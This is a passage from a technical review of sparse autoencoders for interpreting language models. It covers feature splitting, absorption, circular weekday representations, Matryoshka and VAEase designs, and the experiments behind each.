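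Arabic script is an easy case because a computer can recognise it from the characters alone. For a broader sample, one of the researchers rated the interpretability of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron that mixes several concepts can seem to represent only one if its strongest examples are the only ones shown. The researchers considered a latent or neuron fairly interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, meaning that the rater couldn't suggest what the typical neuron represented.

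In "Towards Monosemanticity", Claude also wrote a description of each latent and used it to guess which tokens the latent would make more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, against 50 per cent by chance. The latents had a clear advantage, but their descriptions still left out a good deal.

Bricken and colleagues then replaced the whole MLP output with the SAE's reconstruction of it. The SAE with 4,096 latents preserved 79 per cent of the loss reduction that the MLP provides, and the largest SAE preserved 94.5 per cent. They warn against reading the 79 per cent as the share of the model they had explained, because the remaining loss may depend on a very large number of rare features.

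The same year, Cunningham and colleagues independently found interpretable features in transformers with more than one layer, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. This mattered because a one-layer model is a favourable case, in which each latent affects the output almost linearly.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues moved from this toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in March 2024. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

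The best-known latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The passages that activate it most strongly include a description of the park next to the bridge and someone's plan to see it before sunset. Other bridges, monuments and sights in San Francisco activate it more weakly. It also activates on descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

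Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 examples on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). All the strong activations fitted the description well. The ratings show that the bridge is usually present when the latent fires. They don't show how often the latent fires when the bridge is present, which the researchers found harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept.

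*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes experiments that "clamped" latents, holding them at a fixed value while the model ran. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent fires on errors in code, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Clamping it to three times its maximum made Claude invent an error message for correct code. At minus five times its maximum, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

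The latent for addition is more relevant to compositional structure. It fires on the name of a function that adds two numbers, and also on the name of a second function that calls the first. It therefore depends on what the name stands for in the code, as well as on the name itself. When the researchers activated it on a function that multiplies, Claude described the function as adding and gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2.

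The vivid effects of clamping come from extreme settings, such as ten times a latent's maximum, which text never reaches, or a negative value, which an SAE can't produce. Clamping shows that a direction can push the output a certain way, but not that the model normally relies on that direction.

Ablation keeps the model closer to its normal operation. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a text in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels", and removed the active latents one at a time. The two with the largest effect on the choice of "sad" over "happy" represented sadness and a wish to be alone. Several of the most strongly active latents, such as one for the word "be" in "want to be", were less informative.

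### Splitting and missing features

The number of features found depends on the size of the dictionary. In the one-layer model, the SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which fired mainly on letters, on single digits and on strings that encode ordinary text, respectively. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

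The split between letters and digits makes sense because the model's tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single-digit token can't begin with a digit. The model uses this in its predictions, but the SAE with 512 latents was too coarse to show it. Other splits are less obviously useful. For example, one of the larger dictionaries contained more than a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts.

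One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet split into two in the middle-sized SAE and eleven in the largest. The larger SAEs also had earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so a larger SAE adds new concepts as well as dividing old ones.

Bricken and colleagues suspect that there is an ideal set of features, and that a small dictionary merges similar features from it. If so, the exact size of the dictionary isn't very important. But splitting could also occur if the model's concepts vary continuously and the SAE cuts them into as many pieces as it has latents, so splitting alone can't show which explanation is right.

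Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. An SAE had about an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, an SAE needs about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

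A combination of latents may represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which one could identify from a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. This simple kind of composition would make it difficult to judge how complete a set of latents is, because a search for a New York City latent would find nothing.

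"Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests that its SAEs were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet, and that finding the rest with the same method would take more computing power than training Claude had. The paper also had no rigorous way to check whether the features described the model's computation faithfully. The training loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, and there was no principled way to decide how much of one to trade for the other. Some features may also be spread over several layers, and an SAE trained on one layer would capture only part of them.

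### Public collections since 2024

Gao and colleagues also scaled SAEs to large models in 2024, using the TopK design. Research has since moved on from the two Anthropic studies towards SAE collections that anyone can download. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces these collections from Gemma Scope, which covered every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models, through LlamaScope for Llama-3.1-8B to the more recent Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope.

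Their own collection covers three instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. For the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, they trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they covered only the residual stream of the first nine layers. The dictionaries for the smallest model have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, far fewer than in the Sonnet study, but every layer has its own dictionaries. The SAEs use JumpReLU, which the Gemma Scope team had found slightly better than Gated and TopK.

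In the smallest model, raising the target from 80 to 160 active latents hardly changed the share of variance the SAEs explained, but it generally helped the language model predict text from the SAEs' reconstructions. A small reconstruction error can therefore matter a lot if it removes something the model needs. On attention outputs, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. He and colleagues suggest that feature splitting and the related problem of absorption had broken stable features into less consistent pieces.

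Public SAEs also let other researchers check what the latents do. Most labels still come from the texts that activate a latent. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead multiplied each latent's direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for every token. They then tested whether the ten highest-scoring tokens belonged together, as "freezer", "ice" and "cold" do, and whether the latent's effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

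On average, about 24 per cent of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B passed, though the exact shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. In 88 to 100 per cent of cases tested on two larger models, removing a latent that passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparison latent did. Some latents that failed may still affect which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to, an effect that a label based on activating texts wouldn't reveal.

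### Minimal pairs for grammar and meaning

A latent for the passive voice would be more interesting for a study of compositional structure than one for a bridge. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched for such latents in Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs for all 32 layers. They took 99 English and 46 Chinese phenomena from linguistics textbooks, covering word forms, syntax, meaning and language use. For each phenomenon, they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and 50 that lack it but are otherwise as similar as possible, such as an active version of a passive sentence.

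They scored each latent in two ways. Sufficiency is the chance that adding the phenomenon switches the latent on, given that it was off before. Necessity is the chance that removing the phenomenon switches the latent off, given that it was on before. For example, a latent for the passive might be on for only the passive sentence in 40 of the 50 pairs, on for both sentences in five and off for both in five. Its sufficiency and necessity would both be 40/45, or about 0.89. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

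| Area | Overall score, English | Overall score, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Meaning | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Language use | 0.79 | 0.70 |

These averages cover only the best latents, which Jing and colleagues picked by their scores on the sentence pairs, using GPT-4o to check the activation patterns. With a large dictionary and only 50 pairs, some latents will score well by luck, so the averages would probably be lower on new sentences. The averages are still high enough to suggest that many of the distinctions affect particular latents.

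The interventions were less successful. Jing and colleagues set the chosen latents to 10 to strengthen a phenomenon or to 0 to remove it, and did the same to random latents for comparison. Changing a single latent had no effect that people could easily notice, so GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent. The table gives the percentage of the 50 trials for each phenomenon that showed the intended change.

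| Phenomenon | Strengthened: chosen latents | Strengthened: random latents | Removed: chosen latents | Removed: random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Strengthening worked better than the random comparison every time, though only by about four trials for the past tense. Removal had a clear advantage only for politeness. Most latents are already at zero on any given token, so setting a random one to zero should usually do nothing, yet GPT-4o often classified the phenomenon as weakened. Much of what it detected was probably ordinary variation between generated texts.

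Jing and colleagues conclude that all the phenomena they tested show clear causal effects, but this overstates their results for past tense and simile. They suggest that several latents share each phenomenon, so the others compensate when one is removed. That would explain why removing a latent had weak effects, but it would also mean that no single latent should be labelled with the phenomenon.

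### Dog bites man

Both sentences in a LinguaLens minimal pair are supposed to describe the same event, so each participant's role stays the same. The pairs can show that a latent detects the passive, but not that the SAE's code records who did what to whom.

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" pose the same problem as the dog and the cat in the opening section, because a single list of active features might be identical for both. Separate lists for each token give more information. If latents for "man" and "thing acted on" both fire on the last word of "dog bites man", their shared position links the word to its role. This fails when one activation has to summarise the whole sentence, as it might at the full stop. If "dog", "man", "doer" and "thing acted on" are all active there, the list doesn't show which word has which role.

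A tensor product representation solves this by multiplying the vector for each word by the vector for its role before adding the results. Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" (0, 1), and let "doer" be (1, 0) and "thing acted on" (0, 1). Multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other gives four numbers for each pair:

| Sentence | First pair | Second pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | dog as doer: (1, 0, 0, 0) | man as thing acted on: (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
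| man bites dog | man as doer: (0, 0, 1, 0) | dog as thing acted on: (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The sums differ, and each noun-role pair has its own direction, so an SAE could in principle learn one latent per pair. But 10,000 nouns and five roles make 50,000 pairs, and by the frequency rule from the Sonnet study, learning the rarer pairs would take a larger dictionary than learning the nouns.

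*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) comes closest to testing whether SAEs learn such latents. It trains SAEs on vectors representing whole sentences, including language models' activations at the full stop, and compares the latents with known pairs of a word and its grammatical position, such as "see" as the verb. Ordinary TopK SAEs reconstructed the vectors well but matched the pairs less closely than SAEs trained with labels for the pairs, which did well on both measures.

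The success of the labelled SAEs suggests that sentence vectors contain word-role pairs that can be expressed as a sum of directions. Nothing in the training of the ordinary SAEs favoured those pairs over another sparse code that reconstructs the vectors equally well. The sentence VAEs had a similar problem, since the text alone didn't determine which coordinates should represent which roles. The TopK latents may still be meaningful despite their lower score, because they may divide the sentences in other ways.

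*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) looks for role-specific latents in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, while John is the subject. The paper uses an SAE with 1,024 latents, trained on 2,000 such prompts. For each of 16 names, at least one latent was much more active when the name was the indirect object than when it was the subject, or the reverse. The paper notes that much of the SAE literature would call these indirect-object features because of that correlation.

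A simpler explanation is that the latent makes "Mary" more likely as the next word without representing Mary's role. Such a latent would show the same difference, because the SAE takes its activation from the last token, where the model is about to output the indirect object's name. Prompts that keep the roles but make the subject's name the next word would distinguish the two explanations.

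## Concepts that a single direction does not capture

An SAE adds a multiple of one fixed direction for each active latent. This suits a concept that varies only in degree, but the days of the week have a circular order. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put these two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

A circle of radius one can represent the cyclic order of the days of the week, with the seven days spaced 51.4 degrees apart. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on round to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. Moving two days forward is a rotation of 102.9 degrees from any starting day. A single axis isn't enough, because Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62.

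An SAE with one latent per day can rebuild all seven points exactly. The L1 penalty favours this solution over a dictionary with latents for the two axes and their opposites, where Tuesday would need weights of 0.62 and 0.78, which sum to 1.40 instead of 1. But the code with one latent per day loses the order of the days, because the codes for any two days differ only in which latent is on. The order survives only in the decoder, where Monday's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's. Someone who labelled the latents separately would miss the rotation and would need a table of 49 answers to describe adding one to seven days to each weekday.

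### Finding circles in a dictionary

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for shapes like this in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B. They reasoned that a large SAE would spread many latents around a circle, because two latents alone would both have to be active on every input. An SAE with ten latents did this when they trained it on an artificial circle. Latents from the same shape should then have similar directions, so clustering the dictionary by cosine similarity should group them.

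"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorts about 25,000 sparse-autoencoder latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. It then rebuilds the activations using only the latents in one cluster and plots them along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. One cluster showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Two others showed the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral, the method found circles for days and months.

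A two-dimensional plot may show only a combination of two simpler features, so Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. A feature is also reducible if it is a mixture of features that never occur together, such as separate directions for breeds of dog.

Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measured how close each cluster came. To test for independence, they tried 1,000 rotations and recorded the lowest mutual information, which measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. To test for a mixture, they found the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line. The ideal weekday circle meets neither condition, because its coordinates depend on each other at every angle and a line can pass through at most two of the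 seven days.

Among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, those for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combination of the two tests. Engels and colleagues also inspected about 2,000 clusters in Mistral and found no other clear examples. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Weekday arithmetic

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

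| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but scores about as well as random guessing, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

For the other two models, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the starting day's token to a position on a circle. They then moved that position to another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so the circle held the only remaining information about the day at that token. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

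Edits in the plane found by clustering SAE latents also worked. Each edit's score is the original answer's remaining lead over the new one, so lower is better. At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's plane scored −2.01 and a circle fitted directly to the activations scored −2.58. At layer 6, without refitting, the SAE's plane scored −2.32 and the fitted circle scored 0.03. The SAE therefore found a plane that the model uses, although no single latent represents it.

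### A ring or seven separate points

These edits show that position in the plane affects the answer, but not that points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do, since "very early" moved Mistral's activation for a day towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this interpretation on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to store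 the time of day outside that plane.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle of weekdays at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre instead of along the arc between the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle, but note that weekdays are discrete anyway, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

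If they are right, a latent for each day captures the states that the model uses and loses only their arrangement.

The geometry also suggests how the other autoencoders would represent this circle, though this has not been shown by experiment. A codebook with seven entries would reconstruct the days exactly, but its index numbers, like the SAE's code, would not record their order. It would also move a point on the circle halfway between two neighbouring days to one of them, a distance of 0.45 of the radius. A VAE with two informative coordinates could preserve the order, but its smooth decoder would also produce activations between the days, where the model seems to have no meaningful states. With only one informative coordinate, it would have to cut the circle somewhere and separate two neighbouring days.

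### Why the "S" latent misses "short"

An SAE can also misrepresent a concept that does have its own direction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe to predict a word's first letter from the activation at that word, then searched each Gemma Scope SAE for the latent that best matched each letter's probe.

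In one SAE at layer 3, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly. Another latent, which fires on forms of "short", was active instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

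Removing the "short" latent made the model much less confident that the word begins with S. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of that latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had been carrying the first-letter information in place of the "S" latent, which they call absorption. Absorption is more troublesome than ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, because a researcher cannot tell from the "S" latent that it has exceptions.

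A calculation with two latents shows why training favours absorption. If (1, 0) is the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) is the direction for the word "short", then the activation for "short" is (1, 1). The activation for another S word, ignoring that word's own meaning, is (1, 0).

| Solution | Direction of the "short" latent | Weights on "short" (S latent, "short" latent) | Sum of weights | Sum of weights times direction length |
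|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Absorption | (1, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct both activations exactly, but absorption has a lower penalty. The difference is smaller but still present when the penalty includes the length of each direction, as in Templeton and colleagues' loss. The encoder direction for the S latent is (1, −1), which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short", so the latent is inactive on "short".

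Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for partial absorption, using the sum of weights. If a fraction δ of the S direction moves into the "short" latent, the sum for "short" is 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as δ increases until absorption is complete. They also trained an SAE on artificial data in which a general feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and a more specific one in 5 per cent, always together with the general one. Full absorption reduces the average penalty from these two features from 0.30 to 0.25, and the SAE learned to absorb. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no such penalty, also learned to absorb, because absorption leaves room for another active latent.

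To measure absorption in real SAEs, they counted the words that the probe classified correctly but for which all the main latents for the letter were inactive and one other latent clearly supplied the letter. They divided this count by the total number of words the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active ones. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers.

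The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents together encode the letter. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the final token.

An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also note. Absorption may be one reason removing latents had weak effects in LinguaLens. When Chanin and colleagues tried to change a word's first letter by swapping the letter latents, some words changed completely and others not at all.

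### Nested dictionaries

A larger dictionary gives an SAE more opportunities for absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

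They also describe feature composition, in which an SAE learns one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". This again lets the SAE activate one latent instead of two. It also complicates the search for semantic roles, because an SAE might learn a latent for "dog as doer" even if the model represents the dog and its role separately.

Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. The first *m* latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, and the loss adds up the errors for several values of *m*:

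L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + an auxiliary term,

where x̂ₘ is the copy made from the first *m* latents.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the S latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent fires on "short", the small dictionary's reconstruction is (1, 0) and its squared error is 1. If the S latent doesn't fire, the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 2. The nested loss therefore penalises absorption, but only if the general latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the specific one.

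On artificial data with a hierarchy of features, the Matryoshka SAE kept general latents active in cases where an ordinary SAE left them inactive. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs that averaged 40 active latents per token. The Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption and was better at detecting and removing chosen concepts, but left slightly more of the activations' variance unexplained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the extra reconstructions take more computation, and that nesting doesn't guarantee that every training run will learn the same useful latents.

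Bussmann and colleagues measure composition by the similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's, and the Matryoshka SAE scored lower. But a lower score isn't always better. Each day's direction on the ideal weekday circle has a similarity of 0.62 with its neighbours' directions, so an SAE that represented the days correctly would appear to have more composition.

### Dictionaries with a built-in tree

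Hierarchical SAEs specify more of the structure in advance. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention designs with gates between parent and child latents. If a child could activate only when its parent did, the "short" latent could not be active while the "starts with S" latent was inactive, which would rule out complete absorption between them. But words belong to several hierarchies. "Short" begins with S, is an adjective and describes length, so if a tree gave the "short" latent only one of these features as a parent, that latent could still absorb the other two.

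*Tree SAE* (2026), another hierarchical design, uses Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test to measure absorption and splitting. It counts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 score is above 0.4. This threshold is lenient compared with the 0.81 scored by the S latent that did not activate on "short". Spelling is also an unusually clear hierarchy, since each word has exactly one first letter, so a design that does well on this test may do less well on broader categories of meaning.

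### Concepts spread over groups of latents

Nesting doesn't solve the problem of curved concepts. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They studied curved shapes with few dimensions, which they call manifolds, for concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years. All five kinds of SAE spread each manifold over many more latents than it has dimensions, and many of these latents overlapped in what they represented. An SAE could instead represent a weekday circle with a few latents that span its plane and fire together for every day.

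Most of the SAEs learned some latents that fire on years with a particular last digit and others that carry information about the decade. This is a modest kind of compositional structure, because 1953 and 1963 can share a latent for the final 3. It is easy to miss when looking at one latent at a time.

One way to recover a shape is to group the latents after training, which leaves the SAE and its reconstruction unchanged. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but this can separate latents that belong together, because two latents that span a plane can be perpendicular and the latents for days on opposite sides of the circle point in nearly opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping, using three latents each for colours, days and temperatures. Similarity of direction did not separate the three concepts. Measures based on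 which latents fire together worked much better, as did an Ising model, which also detects latents that tend to exclude each other. Latents for different days rarely fire together, so exclusion can indicate that they belong to the same concept.

Grouping latents with the Ising model recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also revealed a new shape for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The researchers still regard grouping as an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

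### Matching the encoder to the concept

Another approach is to change the encoder. Hindupur and colleagues claim that each SAE suits only some arrangements of concepts, and they tested this on artificial clusters of points. The latents of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but never above about 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate.

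Uncertainty about the day of the week could be a similar case. The days lie around the edge of the circle in the weekday plane, so a straight line can separate each day from the other six. But if activations move towards the centre when the day is uncertain, as Gupta and colleagues found, no straight line in that plane could separate the most uncertain cases from all seven days. A single ReLU latent could detect this uncertainty only with information from outside the plane.

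TopK SAEs had trouble with concepts that differed in dimension. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents, *k*, was larger than the cluster's dimension. A small *k* therefore reconstructs high-dimensional concepts poorly, while a large *k* uses more latents than necessary on low-dimensional ones.

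Their alternative, SpaDE, measures the distance from an activation to each of a set of learned points. This resembles a codebook lookup, except that SpaDE can give positive weights to several points at once. The weights must sum to one, but the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster, and also at detecting parts of speech in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

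SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can divide a concept too finely if its code is very sparse. Hindupur and colleagues tested it only on mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb in their grammar. A sentence's doer and action are present at the same time, so these experiments don't show whether SpaDE would separate them.

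## Variational and sparse autoencoders on the same activations

The TopK SAEs in the previous section reconstructed a cluster well only when they had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions, so no single number of active latents suited every cluster. A VAE can also leave coordinates unused, but training determines how many, so the researcher doesn't have to set the number. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained VAEs and SAEs on the same data, including language-model activations, and built a hybrid of the two.

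### Switching a coordinate off with noise

An inactive latent is zero in an SAE, but in a VAE it is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This noise adds nothing to the KL term, but the decoder has to ignore it.

A linear decoder can ignore a coordinate only by giving it a weight of zero, and its weights are the same for every input. Let W be the decoder's matrix, wⱼ its column for coordinate j, and μ and σⱼ the encoder's means and standard deviations. The average reconstruction loss for an input x is then, apart from a term that depends only on γ,

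(‖x − Wμ‖² + Σ σⱼ²‖wⱼ‖²) / 2γ.

The decoder's variance, γ, is learned along with the weights. It shrinks as the reconstructions improve, so any noise that gets through the decoder adds more to the loss.

Suppose the data lie on two planes in a four-dimensional space. Points on one plane have the form (a, b, 0, 0), and points on the other have the form (0, 0, c, d). An SAE can encode (2, 1, 0, 0) with latents 1 and 2, and (0, 0, 3, 1) with latents 3 and 4. Lu and colleagues call this adaptive sparsity, because the set of active latents changes with the input.

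A VAE that filled coordinates 3 and 4 with noise for the point (2, 1, 0, 0) might output (2, 1, −0.7, 1.2). Setting the decoder's weights for these coordinates to zero would remove the noise, but the VAE could then no longer reconstruct the other plane. The only alternative is to encode the two zeros precisely. With γ = 0.01 and decoder columns of length one, leaving the noise in adds 50 nats per coordinate to the loss. Encoding a zero with the best σ adds about 2.3 nats, including both the KL term and the remaining noise. The VAE therefore keeps all four coordinates active for every point, which is called fixed sparsity, although each point needs only two.

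In principle, a nonlinear decoder could avoid this problem by reserving some permanently active coordinates to indicate which of the others contain information. Lu and colleagues argue that this takes a complicated decoder, and that a decoder with enough capacity can instead memorise a finite training set using a single active coordinate. Placing an extra layer before a linear decoder doesn't solve the problem either, because the KL term acts only on the code, and the layer can still turn a sparse code into a dense one.

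### One minus the standard deviation

The encoder already computes which coordinates are noise, since their standard deviations are close to 1. The hybrid, VAEase, uses this information by changing what the decoder receives from z to

z̃ⱼ = (1 − σⱼ)zⱼ.

For an inactive coordinate with σ = 1, every draw is multiplied by 0. The decoder therefore receives an exact zero, as it would from an SAE, and can keep its weight for inputs that do use the coordinate. For an active coordinate with mean 2 and σ = 0.1, a draw of 2.05 is multiplied by 0.9, giving about 1.85. A decoder weight of 1.11 restores the original number, and the required weight approaches 1 as σ approaches zero.

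The noise that reaches the decoder has variance σ²(1 − σ)². This is zero when σ is 0 or 1 and greatest when σ is 0.5, so the reconstruction loss pushes each coordinate to be either precise (σ near 0) or off (σ near 1). On the two planes, VAEase can switch off the two coordinates that each point doesn't need without increasing the loss.

Giving the decoder σ as a separate input would not work, because the encoder could store the data in the standard deviations, and the decoder could read it from there and ignore z. The KL term would penalise this only slightly and would no longer favour a sparse code.

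### A theorem about unions of manifolds

Lu and colleagues prove that the best possible VAEase solution uses the right number of coordinates, under these assumptions:

- The data lie on finitely many manifolds, where the i-th has dimension rᵢ and a smooth, invertible map to ordinary rᵢ-dimensional space. At most one manifold is a single point.
- Each manifold has positive probability, and no lower-dimensional part of a manifold does.
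- The functions that compute the encoder's and decoder's means are Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in the input can change the output by at most a fixed multiple.
- The number of latents is at least the sum of all the rᵢ.

As γ approaches zero, the reconstruction error at a global minimum of the loss also approaches zero. The number of active latents equals rᵢ for all points on the i-th manifold except a fraction that also approaches zero. The manifolds may overlap.

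An ordinary VAE can't always achieve this. Lu and colleagues give the example of using one latent to encode a line and a special point on it, where the latent must be active for the line but not for the point. If the latent is noise at the point, the decoder must output that same point for almost every draw. This leaves only a tiny range of likely values for nearby parts of the line, where the decoder would have to change faster than Lipschitz continuity allows. VAEase avoids this conflict by turning all the noise into the single value 0.

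The requirement on the number of latents is a serious limitation for language. The opening section's dictionary of 1,000 directions, with two active at a time, produces 499,500 two-dimensional pieces. Their dimensions add up to 999,000, so the theorem covers these data only if VAEase has at least that many latents. The proof gives every manifold its own block of latents, whereas an SAE needs only 1,000 latents because it reuses each direction in many pairs. The theorem also concerns only the number of active latents, not what they represent, and any two axes in a plane give the same count.

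Finding a global minimum is a separate problem. Lu and colleagues prove that the VAEase loss has one minimum, apart from changes of sign, when there is a single data point and the decoder's directions are known in advance. The SAE loss can have 2ᵈ local minima in d dimensions. Averaging over the noise in VAEase removes the bad local minima. The proof doesn't cover training on real data, where the model must also learn the directions.

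### Shapes with known dimensions

Lu and colleagues first generated 500,000 points on three flat, four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. A harder dataset had four curved manifolds in 100 dimensions. They compared VAEase with a VAE and three SAEs, one with an L1 penalty, one with a logarithmic penalty and one with TopK. For TopK, they set k to the dimension of the largest manifold. The table gives the number of active latents for each manifold.

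| Manifold | True dimension | SAE, L1 | SAE, logarithmic | SAE, TopK | VAE | VAEase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flat | 4 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Second flat | 4 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Third flat | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 4 |
| First curved | 5 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Second curved | 5 | 26 | 28 | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Third curved | 10 | 39 | 39 | 18 | 20 | 11 |
| Fourth curved | 10 | 29 | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |

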